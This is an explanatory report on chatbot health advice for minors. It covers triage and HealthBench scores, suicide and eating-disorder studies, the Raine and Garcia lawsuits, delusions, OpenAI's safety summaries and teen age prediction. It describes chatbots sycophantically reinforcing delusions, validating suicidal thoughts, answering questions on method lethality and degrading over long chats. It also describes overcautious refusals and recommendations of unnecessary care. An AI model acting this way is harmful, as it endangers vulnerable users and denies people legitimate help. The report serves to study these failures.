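Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so its poor asthma results still hold for the product as it was in January 2026. But 52% is not a fair estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. On the basic scenarios, without the variations in race, gender and circumstances, ChatGPT Health gave an acceptable answer 80% of the time, close to the newer models' 81.8%.

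Across all 60 rewritten scenarios, 60% of the prose answers made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, but only 37% asked a direct question. The share that asked one ranged from 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. Conditional advice can be good, as long as the user understands the condition and checks it again when things change.

Asking a chatbot how sure it is doesn't help identify bad advice. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used 112 written cases and asked for a confidence rating with each answer. The chatbots rated their confidence as high 95.6% of the time, including in all 23 cases in which they missed an emergency.

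A chatbot's intended users may also affect its advice. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) found that a tool for physicians leaned towards caution. Too much caution is also a problem. When ChatGPT Health had only symptoms and history for problems that needed no treatment, it recommended unnecessary care in 61 of 64 answers.

### What a HealthBench score means

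OpenAI's main health test is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations about health, mostly with several messages. Doctors wrote separate criteria for each conversation, covering such things as which facts to include and whether to avoid jargon. The model writes the next reply, and GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, checks which criteria the reply meets, as HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains. Some criteria describe mistakes and carry negative points. The score is

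score = points for all criteria met / total positive points available

A 16-year-old with asthma might ask whether she can take ibuprofen for period pain. The doctors might give 10 points for a warning that ibuprofen triggers asthma attacks in some people. Asking whether she has taken it before, giving the correct dose and suggesting an alternative might earn 5 points each, for a maximum of 25. A reply that gives only the warning and the correct dose would score 15/25, or 60%. If it also calls ibuprofen safe for everyone, and the doctors deduct 8 points for that, the score falls to 7/25, or 28%.

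Longer replies have more chances to meet criteria, so OpenAI now adjusts scores for length. It ran several models at different levels of verbosity to estimate how much extra length raises the score. The formula for the main HealthBench set is

adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (average length − 2,000) / 500

On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5.6 Sol had a raw score of 52.1. Its answers averaged 1,514 characters, and it gained 2.9 points for being shorter than 2,000, which brought it to the published 55.0. The length adjustment raised GPT-5.5 Instant from 50.9 to 51.4. Sol's published score was 3.6 points higher than GPT-5.5 Instant's, but its raw score was only 1.2 points higher, so two-thirds of the improvement came from the adjustment. Shorter answers are easier to use, so the adjustment is reasonable, but it makes the gain in medical content look larger than it was.

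OpenAI reports four versions of the test. The table compares the models in its August card with those in its September card for GPT-6 Astra, and includes a correction OpenAI made on 22 September.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (August card) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August card) | GPT-5.6 Sol (September card) | GPT-6 Astra (September card) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 51.4 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.9 | 31.4 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
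| HealthBench Consensus | 94.7 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 38.4 | 54.0 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

Sol's scores differ between the cards, probably because OpenAI tested a different version or allowed the model more time to reason, so comparisons are safest within one card.

The same model can score 31.4 on Hard and 95.5 on Consensus because the sets measure different things. Consensus uses a short list of important behaviours that several doctors agreed on, such as sending a user with a clear emergency to get help. In the ibuprofen example, the asthma warning might be the only criterion that counts, in which case the same reply would score 100% on Consensus and 60% on the full test. Hard contains 1,000 conversations that OpenAI selected because models did badly on them. GPT-4o scored 0% on Hard when OpenAI created the set, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Universal Medical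 Intelligence*. A score of 31.4 therefore doesn't mean 69% of Sol's answers were wrong or dangerous. Doctors also wrote the criteria for prepared conversations in which the user's messages are fixed, so a score of 95.5 doesn't mean ordinary users get good advice 95.5% of the time.

OpenAI believes the main test is approaching a "noise ceiling", where differences between leading models reflect flaws in the test more than differences in ability. It recommends measuring further progress with HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' questions. That makes sense for comparing the strongest models, but clinicians' questions are less relevant to a frightened teenager.

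The choice of grader affects scores more than rankings. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had graders from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score the same answers from 20 models. The three graders ranked the models almost identically, but the most lenient gave scores about 12 points higher on average than the strictest. That gap is larger than the difference between GPT-5.5 Instant's and GPT-6 Astra's scores on the main test.

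Flathers and colleagues examined how models handled mental health. HealthBench has no labels for medical topics, so they used a model to search its conversations and had three clinicians review the results. They found 610 relevant conversations, 12.2% of the total. The top five models, which included GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, scored between 61.0 and 62.7, too close to separate statistically. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, scored 17.6.

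The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot all scored lower than their predecessors. Flathers and colleagues conclude that general progress doesn't automatically improve conversations about mental health. Answer length may explain part of the drop, however, because they used HealthBench's original scoring, without the adjustment for length. In OpenAI's September card, GPT-5.6 Sol also trails GPT-5.5 on the main test before the adjustment, by 55.6 to 58.4, but leads by 57.0 to 56.5 after it. Anthropic's drop (2.9 points) and Moonshot's (5.9) were larger than OpenAI's (1.4), and it is hard to say how much of either would remain after the adjustment without knowing how long the models' answers were.

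### What these tests miss for minors

The evidence on health advice comes almost entirely from studies of real or fictional adults. Bean and colleagues matched their participants to the adult population. The prompts for ChatGPT Health described every patient as a man or a woman, and Mount Sinai lists children's care and medication safety as subjects for future research. HealthBench may well contain questions about children, but someone would have to identify them, as Flathers and colleagues did for mental health, to calculate a separate score. OpenAI's tests for users under 18 measure whether answers follow its content rules, such as those on eating disorders, not whether medical advice is correct for a young person's age.

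The correct health advice can depend on age. Doctors calculate many children's doses from body weight, and they generally avoid giving aspirin to children and younger teenagers because of its link to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the brain and liver. They also judge a child's weight against charts for age and sex, because a diet that is harmless for an adult can interfere with growth. A chatbot that doesn't know the user is 12 can therefore give advice that is correct only for an adult. As in the Oxford study, the user has left out something that matters, but few children would think to mention their age when asking about a headache tablet.

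Young people may also find symptoms harder to describe. A younger child may not know whether a pain is sharp or dull, or when it started, and a teenager may know but be too embarrassed to say. Boys with a twisted testicle, for example, sometimes complain only of stomach pain, and surgeons usually have just a few hours to save the testicle. Adults omitted important details even with a written scenario in front of them, so adolescents describing their own bodies could easily omit more, though they might also tell a chatbot things they would hide from a doctor. A study like the one at Oxford, with adolescent participants, could test this.

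An adult whom a chatbot tells to see a doctor within two days can usually make an appointment, but a 15-year-old may need a parent's permission, depending on where she lives and what care she needs. In England, a person under 16 can consent to treatment if the clinician judges that she understands it well enough. US states set their own rules and commonly let minors consent to some services, such as testing for sexually transmitted infections. A chatbot that wrongly tells a minor she needs a parent's permission could keep her from getting care, but none of the triage studies would count that as a mistake.

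Confidentiality raises a similar problem. A teenager may want to know whether the clinic will tell her parents, and even if it doesn't, it may send a bill to the family's insurer. She may also wonder who can read her conversation with the chatbot. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, most young people who had asked a chatbot about their mental health had told nobody. Even when "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours" is the correct level of urgency, someone in that position may not follow the advice unless the answer also explains how she can see one and who will find out.

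## Self-harm, eating disorders and delusions in long conversations

A triage test puts a whole case into one prompt, but people in distress often don't. They may talk to a chatbot for an hour, or every night for months, and mention the most worrying facts in passing. A chatbot that answers a single alarming message well can still fail in such a conversation.

In *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might respond to a first mention of suicide with a crisis referral, such as a hotline number, but many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

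### Why long conversations are harder

Part of the problem is arithmetic. If a chatbot handles each risky message safely with probability s, and its mistakes are independent of one another, then over n risky messages

P(at least one unsafe answer) = 1 − sⁿ

| Share of risky messages handled safely | 10 messages | 50 messages | 100 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 99% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
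| 95% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

If mistakes were independent, a chatbot that passes 99% of single-message tests would probably fail at least once in a hundred risky messages, even if its safeguards never weakened. But in real conversations mistakes are not independent. A chatbot may stay careful for a while after recognising a crisis, or keep missing one that it missed at first.

Signs of danger may also be spread across several mild remarks. Suppose the 15-year-old who skips meals never describes her plan in one message. Over an hour she asks about the calories in a school lunch, says she hates her class photo, mentions that she prefers to eat alone, asks about running before school and wonders whether self-control can be learned. Plenty of healthy teenagers write such things. If 1 in 100 girls her age has an eating disorder, and each remark is twice as common among those girls as among the rest,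 one remark raises the chance that she has one from 1% to about 2%. Five remarks double the odds five times, from 1:99 to 32:99, or a chance of about 24%. The remarks overlap in meaning, so the real increase would be smaller. But a safety classifier that scored each message separately would never estimate a chance above about 2%.

Earlier remarks may lose influence too. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a product has to cut or summarise anything beyond that. Within the window, an operation called attention sets how much each earlier fragment of text affects the next one. The weights add up to 1:

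weight of fragment i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

Here sᵢ is a score for how relevant fragment i is at that moment. If one worrying fragment scores 5 points above all the others, it gets about 13% of the weight in a conversation of 1,000 fragments but only 0.7% in one of 20,000. Real models run many attention operations side by side and can learn to give important text much higher scores, so the loss of weight may be far smaller. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found some evidence that distance matters, as a stored profile had less effect on a model's answers when a long conversation separated it from the question. A remark about suicide might lose influence in the same way, but this is conjecture.

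A model's own earlier replies also influence what it says next, because it is trained to continue text plausibly. After fifty intimate, admiring replies, another one is the most likely continuation. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of earlier conversation by cutting off transcripts of real therapy sessions after 50, 100, 150 or more turns and adding a message that showed a serious symptom. The models replied slightly better than when they saw the message alone.

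Length by itself did no harm in that test. The transcripts contained a human therapist's replies, which gave the models good examples to follow, and the clients had matching symptoms, which gave the models more warning. In an ordinary long chat, the chatbot wrote the earlier replies itself. Researchers could separate these effects by keeping the client's words and replacing the therapist's replies with flattering ones.

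Requests framed as fiction or schoolwork pose a different difficulty, because the stated purpose may be false. Most people who say they are writing a novel about suicide or doing a health-class assignment are telling the truth, so a chatbot that refuses them all fails writers and students, but one that accepts every such explanation lets anyone get around its rules. The chatbot doesn't have to guess the user's motive, because a dangerous detail is just as dangerous inside a story. It can write about a character's grief and leave out the practical detail. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes this approach, called safe completion, in which the model refuses the unsafe part of a request and helps with the rest where it safely can.

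### Thirty questions about suicide

Many tests of chatbots still use single messages. In August 2025 a team led by Ryan McBain of RAND published a study based on 30 hypothetical questions about suicide, which clinicians had sorted into five levels of risk. The team put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, for 9,000 answers in total (HealthDay, 2025). Repetition matters because chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal one time and an answer the next.

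According to PsyPost, two researchers coded every answer as direct if it gave specific information related to the question, or indirect if it deflected, generalised or refused. For indirect answers, they also noted whether the chatbot suggested getting help.

None of the three chatbots ever directly answered a very-high-risk question. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones, such as questions about suicide statistics, while Gemini did so only 25% of the time. At the levels in between, the chatbots' answers matched the risk less closely. Psychiatric News (2025) reports that ChatGPT directly answered 78% of high-risk questions and 73% of low-risk ones, although a chatbot that followed the clinicians' judgement would answer less often as the risk rose. McBain and his co-authors were particularly worried that ChatGPT and Claude tended to answer questions about how lethal different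 methods are.

McBain told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the result for the very-high-risk questions was "quite reassuring". That reassurance applies to openly dangerous requests made outside a longer conversation. The coding measured whether a chatbot answered, not how well it responded. A bereaved teenager who asks how common suicide is may only feel turned away by Gemini's refusal, even though refusing looks safe. The 9,000 answers also came from just 30 questions, so the findings are precise for those questions but much less certain for the thousands of other ways a person might ask.

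Journalists soon found exceptions to the study's results. Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide* reports a re-test with the study's questions in which both chatbots responded to more extreme questions than they had in the study. A few attempts by reporters can't establish a rate, but they show that the products don't always behave as they did every time in the study. The difference might come from model versions, settings or earlier messages in the same chat.

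All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The later study with the most similar design is the 2026 test of psychiatric triage in 15 leading chatbots, which also used single messages and still found missed emergencies.

### Replies to therapy-style messages

Moore and colleagues asked whether a chatbot could replace a therapist. They reviewed ten professional guidelines and treatment manuals and listed 17 features of good care, including not stigmatising patients and not going along with delusions. They then tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and the older Llama 2. In each test, they gave the models a system prompt based on the guidelines to help them perform as well as possible.

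The first experiment measured stigma. It gave the models 72 short descriptions of invented people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary daily troubles, along with survey questions such as whether they would work closely with the person or expected the person to be violent. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time, and the largest Llama 3.1 model did so 75% of the time. No model gave stigmatising answers about people with ordinary troubles, and most showed more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression.

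The multiple-choice questions were written for people, and a question about whom you would let marry into your family doesn't really apply to a chatbot. The researchers accept that survey answers may not predict how a model treats a user. The experiment did not test whether a teenager who mentions a diagnosis gets worse advice than one who doesn't, but the results are a reason to check.

In the second, more directly relevant experiment, a psychiatrist on the team wrote ten messages, two for each of five symptoms, and a yes-or-no question to judge each reply. In one message, a user who has just lost a job asks for a factual list that could help someone plan a suicide, and a good reply doesn't supply it. In another, the user is certain of being dead and can't understand why everyone is acting normally, and a good reply says that the user is probably alive. GPT-4o graded the replies. Two members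 of the team checked 100 of them, and agreement was 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Symptom | Appropriate replies |
|---|---|
| Mania | Almost all |
| Suicidal thoughts | About 80% |
| Hallucinations | About 60%, but all of GPT-4o's |
| Obsessions and compulsions | About 60%, but almost all of the largest Llama 3.1's |
| Delusions | About 45% for GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 |

The two 60% figures in the table exclude Llama 2, which did consistently worse. Overall, no model replied appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 93% for 16 human therapists. Five therapy chatbots on the market, tested without the special system prompt, replied appropriately about 50% of the time.

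With only two messages per symptom, one badly chosen message could change a rate substantially. The criterion for the delusion about being dead is also debatable. All the models asked that user to say more, which a therapist might reasonably do before challenging the belief. Even so, the therapists did much better when judged by the same criteria. The failure with the job-loss message is harder to excuse, because two adjacent sentences showed the risk and some models still treated the second as a plain request for facts.

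Llama 2 did much worse than the newer models, which suggests that safety training had helped. Among the newer models, larger ones were not reliably safer. These results are for models from early 2025, and later scores are only partly reassuring. When Flathers and colleagues graded mental-health conversations in 2026, the newest models did far better than early ones but slightly worse than their immediate predecessors.

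### Eating disorders

Moore and colleagues wrote no messages about eating disorders, and McBain's questions were all about suicide. Conversations about food may well be harder to judge than conversations about suicide. Someone planning suicide may eventually say so, whereas a teenager with an eating disorder can talk for weeks about fitness, recipes and willpower without writing anything that would alarm a stranger. Many of these users see the disorder as an achievement and want praise for it. Ordinary writing about diets constantly praises weight loss, so a model has learned that praise is the usual reply.

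A chatbot made for people with eating disorders can also give harmful advice. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States took down its chatbot, Tessa, after users reported that it had given them dieting advice. Advice that could be correct for most adults could still harm nearly everyone who came to that website for help.

A chatbot has to detect when a user keeps returning to food and control, and stop supplying numbers such as calorie counts. But it can also overreact, because teenage athletes have good reasons to ask about calories.

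### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, makes seven claims, including negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if the company was not careless.

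According to Edelson PC (2026), the family's law firm, the complaint alleges that GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him specific harmful information. Fortune (2025) reports that the parents also allege OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them. According to the complaint, those systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. The family also alleges that OpenAI blocks users who seek copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

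OpenAI first expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the filing. It published its acknowledgement about long conversations on the day the family sued. In its formal answer that November, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that he got around its safeguards in breach of the terms of use, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

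No court has decided which account is right. Both sides' claims about the conversations could be true, since a chatbot could recommend help 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between. OpenAI described this pattern in its acknowledgement. A hundred referrals would also show that the system repeatedly detected the danger, which could help either side.

In February 2026 a judge coordinated the case with others against OpenAI in California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve cases. According to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the Raines, the San Francisco court will handle the pretrial stages together because the cases raise common questions of law and fact. Coordination makes the litigation more efficient but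 doesn't indicate who should win.

The cases were still at an early stage in August, when the judge approved a leadership team of plaintiffs' lawyers, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. *Raine* still appears to be pending in December 2026, with no verdict or settlement reported. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight suits against OpenAI by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October.

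### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The earlier case concerned a different kind of product, Character.AI, which let users talk to fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had since hired the founders. Fortune (2026) reports that the boy had sexualised conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. The family alleged that the product had drawn him into a harmful attachment and contributed to his death.

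Character.AI argued that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covered what its chatbots wrote. Google said it was a separate company and had not designed or managed the app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss most of the case. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. A summary by Tech Justice Law Project, on the plaintiffs' side, emphasises that she also let claims against Google and the founders go ahead. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim, so the ruling did not establish what happened.

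In January 2026 the parties agreed in principle to settle. They disclosed no terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability. The defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to KEYT. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. That period ended in April, and there is no public sign that anyone reopened the case. As of December 2026 it therefore appears to be over, without a trial or any finding about what caused the boy's death. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the company filed for bankruptcy in October.

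### Do chatbots cause delusions?

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite clear evidence against it, such as the belief that the neighbours are spies. Delusions are a symptom of psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality, and also occur in severe mania, a period of abnormally high energy and confidence. They are hard for an agreeable chatbot to handle well because the user states a false premise with complete conviction.

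Much of what the public knows about individual cases comes from lawsuits, which present one side. Several of the coordinated California suits allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs. In another suit, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions in the weeks before the deaths. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge let that suit continue in April 2026. The judge rejected an argument that the suit duplicated a state case and did not rule on whether the chatbot was to blame. A man with bipolar disorder has also sued, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*).

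Models in the experiment by Moore and colleagues responded well to nearly every message showing mania, but if that last allegation is true, passing a test with one message offers little protection over weeks of conversation. The experiment is also the clearest evidence that models mishandle delusions, since even the better ones replied appropriately less than half the time. But its users were invented, so it could not show whether a real person's belief would grow stronger.

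There are three main positions on whether chatbots cause psychosis. The strongest is that a chatbot can make a previously healthy person psychotic. A more moderate one is that it worsens an illness that has already begun or that the person was prone to. Sceptics suspect that chatbot use often only accompanies the illness, because a person who is becoming manic or psychotic sleeps less, writes more and talks about the new belief to anyone who will listen.

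Case reports can't show whether chatbots cause or worsen psychosis, because some users would develop it anyway. Psychotic disorders begin in very roughly 25 of every 100,000 people each year. Among 800 million users, that would be about 200,000 new cases a year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of those people would have long, strange conversations with a chatbot. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly users, or some 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure doesn't separate people whom ChatGPT made worse from people who were already ill.

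Moore and colleagues knew of only one randomised trial of an AI therapist. In that trial, the chatbot reduced common mental-health problems more than being on a waiting list did. But the trial excluded people with mania, psychosis or active suicidal thoughts, and clinicians reviewed every message the chatbot sent. Its good results are therefore weak evidence about the people at the centre of the lawsuits, who used a general chatbot with no clinician watching.

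It would be unethical to assign people with psychosis to a chatbot that agrees with them, but OpenAI has records that could help show whether such a chatbot makes delusions worse. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 reached users on known dates, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company could take users who had already expressed strange beliefs and compare their messages from before, during and after the update. If the messages became more extreme only while the more sycophantic model was running, that would be much better evidence of worsening than any single case. The comparison would be weaker evidence on whether chatbots can cause a psychotic illness, because a few days may be too short for a full illness to develop.

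For now, the most plausible position is the moderate one, that chatbots can worsen existing delusions. Clinical guidelines tell therapists not to go along with delusions because this can cause harm, and there is no obvious reason why a chatbot's agreement would be harmless. The claim that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people is much less well supported. A court may not need to choose between these positions, because under California law a product can count as a cause if it was a substantial factor in the harm, even when an existing illness was another.

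### Safety summaries

In May 2026 OpenAI announced changes intended to help ChatGPT recognise danger that emerges gradually. It trained the model to connect warning signs within a conversation, and it introduced safety summaries, which carry information about those signs into later conversations.

A safety summary is a short factual note about earlier context that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. A separate model trained for safety reasoning writes it. ChatGPT uses the note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern, for instance to calm the situation, withhold details or suggest a safer alternative. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and separates them from ChatGPT's ordinary memory of a user's preferences. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should take it into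 account.

A user might write on Monday that life is no longer worth living, then on Thursday ask an ordinary-looking question whose answer could help with a suicide plan. A model that saw only Thursday's message would probably answer it. If the model also had a note about Monday's message, it could decline to answer the dangerous part and ask how the user was.

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations it had designed to be difficult. The table shows how much performance on safe responses improved.

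| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Risk emerges within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Risk emerges across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 39% improvement could mean that the share of safe responses became 1.39 times as large or that it rose by 39 percentage points. In the first case, the share was at most 72% before, since anything higher would now exceed 100%. In the second, it was at most 61%. Either way, the earlier version failed at least 28% of these tests. By the same reasoning, it failed at least a third of the tests on suicide and self-harm within one long conversation.

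The improvement is evidence that models had been missing risk visible in the earlier context. It doesn't show whether this happened because the earlier context had come to have less influence on their replies, because they were conforming to their previous replies, or because nobody had trained them to make the connection. OpenAI also changed its model policies and training in the same work, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the summaries.

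In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note can affect later conversations. If the system misread a novelist's draft as a confession, the novelist might get guarded answers for some time without knowing why. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes in everyday chats. That is a good sign, but this test could easily miss a small group of people whom the system had wrongly treated as a threat or at risk.

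The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI has mentioned biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions, but not eating disorders or delusions, which also develop over weeks. Ordinary memory could even make things worse for users with these problems. If it stores a delusion as a fact about the user's life, the next conversation will start from that false premise.

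## How a chatbot decides that a user is a minor, and what then changes

A company can apply stricter rules to minors only if it can tell which users are minors. Users of most chatbots give a birth date when they open an account, but a child can easily enter a false one. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their behaviour as well. Since 18 August it has moved accounts that seem to belong to minors into a separate setting called ChatGPT for Teens.

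### From sign-up to appeal

Suppose the 15-year-old who plans to skip dinner opens a ChatGPT account and says she is 19. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 goes straight into the teen setting, but she may well start in the adult version.

An age-prediction model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals including how long the account has existed, when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics of conversation. Each signal is weak on its own, since many adults ask about quadratic equations or are online at four in the afternoon. A user who does both and is inactive during school hours is probably a pupil, but a maths teacher could show the same pattern.

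If the estimate points to a minor, OpenAI moves the account into the teen setting, emails the user and offers a way to prove their age. The user can ignore the message and keep using ChatGPT with the teen protections. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that the system now keeps checking new signals. OpenAI can therefore move an account into the teen setting long after sign-up, and can move it back if it later concludes that the user is an adult.

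The maths teacher would probably want to appeal. She can do this from her settings through Persona, an outside company that checks ages. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes them within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimate of her age. If Persona confirms that she is an adult, OpenAI lifts the teen protections and stops running age prediction on her account.

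Users whom Persona verifies as adults are exempt from further age prediction. This saves adults from having to appeal twice, but it makes a mistake by Persona hard to undo. A selfie without an ID gives only an estimate, which is least useful for people close to 18. A 17-year-old who passed as an adult, or had an older cousin take the selfie, would be exempt too.

The system also needs an account to examine. When ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age. Outside testers have since looked into detection. ChatGPT is meant for people aged 13 and over, but its age setting has only two categories, under 18 and 18 or over, so an 11-year-old whom the system identifies as a minor would presumably get the rules OpenAI wrote for teenagers.

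### Missed minors and misfiled adults

OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction is imperfect but gives no error rates in its announcement or on its help page. In a hypothetical example, suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and the system correctly flags 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would flag 90 minors and 45 adults, and miss 10 minors. A third of the 135 flagged accounts would therefore belong to adults, even though the system classifies 95% of adults correctly.

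The company can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. An age-prediction model typically gives each account a probability of belonging to a minor, and the company chooses the cut-off above which it applies the teen rules. The table adds two more invented cut-offs for the same 1,000 accounts.

| Cut-off | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults misfiled | Adults among flagged accounts |
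|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 30 | 9 | 11% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 45 | 33% |
| Low | 98 | 2 | 180 | 65% |

Lowering the cut-off from high to middle correctly identifies 20 more minors but misclassifies 36 more adults as minors, or about two adults for each additional minor identified. Lowering it again, from middle to low, identifies only 8 more minors and misclassifies 135 more adults, or about 17 for each additional minor.

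Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm each error does. If p is the probability that an account belongs to a minor, M the harm of missing a minor and A the harm of misfiling an adult, the company should apply the teen rules when

p × M > (1 − p) × A, or p > A / (A + M)

If treating a minor as an adult is nine times as harmful as treating an adult as a minor, the chatbot should treat a user as a minor once the estimated probability that they are one reaches 10%. The cut-off should be 50% if the two errors are equally harmful.

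The fewer minors use a product, the more adults it will also wrongly flag for each minor it correctly flags. If only 20 of the 1,000 accounts belonged to minors, a system with the same 90% and 5% rates would flag 18 minors and 49 adults, so 73% of the flagged accounts would belong to adults.

The option to appeal is a good reason to choose a low cut-off. An adult misclassified as a minor will probably notice and can prove their age, whereas a teenager in the adult version has little reason to complain. If 30 of the 45 misclassified adults appealed successfully, only 15 would remain in the wrong setting. But some adults have no ID, and others don't want to scan their face before asking about an embarrassing illness.

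OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) says OpenAI will give users the under-18 experience when it isn't confident about their age or has incomplete information. Taken literally, this would put almost every new account in the teen setting, because OpenAI knows very little about a new user. The practical effect depends on how much uncertainty OpenAI accepts, which the announcement doesn't specify.

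An overall catch rate can also hide the worst mistakes. Vaishnavi J (2025), in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, asked what accuracy is good enough when the system mistakes a 13-year-old for an adult. Missing ten users who turn 18 next month would do much less harm than missing ten 13-year-olds, but both would give a catch rate of 90% in the invented example. Separate rates for each year of age would be more informative.

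### The under-18 principles

In December 2025 OpenAI added under-18 principles to the Model Spec, after showing a draft to outside experts, including the American Psychological Association. They rest on four commitments:

- Safety comes first, even at the expense of other goals.
- ChatGPT should encourage teenagers to seek support offline, from people and services they can trust.
- It should treat them as teenagers, without talking down to them or treating them as adults.
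- It should be open about what they can expect from it.

The model should take extra care with self-harm and suicide, romantic or sexualised role play, graphic or explicit content, dangerous activities and substances, and body image and disordered eating. The same applies when a teenager asks it to keep unsafe behaviour secret. If there is imminent danger, it should urge the user to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

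These commitments can conflict. A 16-year-old on her way to a party might ask how strong cider is compared with beer. Putting safety first could mean refusing to discuss alcohol, while treating her as a teenager could mean answering honestly and explaining the risks. OpenAI ranks safety highest, but this doesn't settle which response to give, because the honest answer may well be safer if she is going to drink anyway.

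The August 2026 update went further on relationships. ChatGPT should now avoid all romantic language with minors, and should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* reports that terms of endearment are also banned. This covers cases that a ban on romantic role play might miss, such as ChatGPT calling a user "sweetheart" while explaining a chemistry problem.

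Teenagers can still change ChatGPT's manner, as Torney and Radesky found settings in a teen account for a "friendly" style and for more warmth and enthusiasm. They suspect that a warm voice could have an emotional effect whatever the chatbot says about itself. These settings might also make answers less accurate, as warm system prompts often did in experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues.

At the end of October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they showed no sign of violent intent. A teenager researching how burglar alarms work for a school project may therefore get less detail than an adult would.

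### The same question from an adult and a teenager

In this invented example, an adult and a 15-year-old each ask ChatGPT for a plan to go without food for two days before a beach holiday. ChatGPT should answer them differently.

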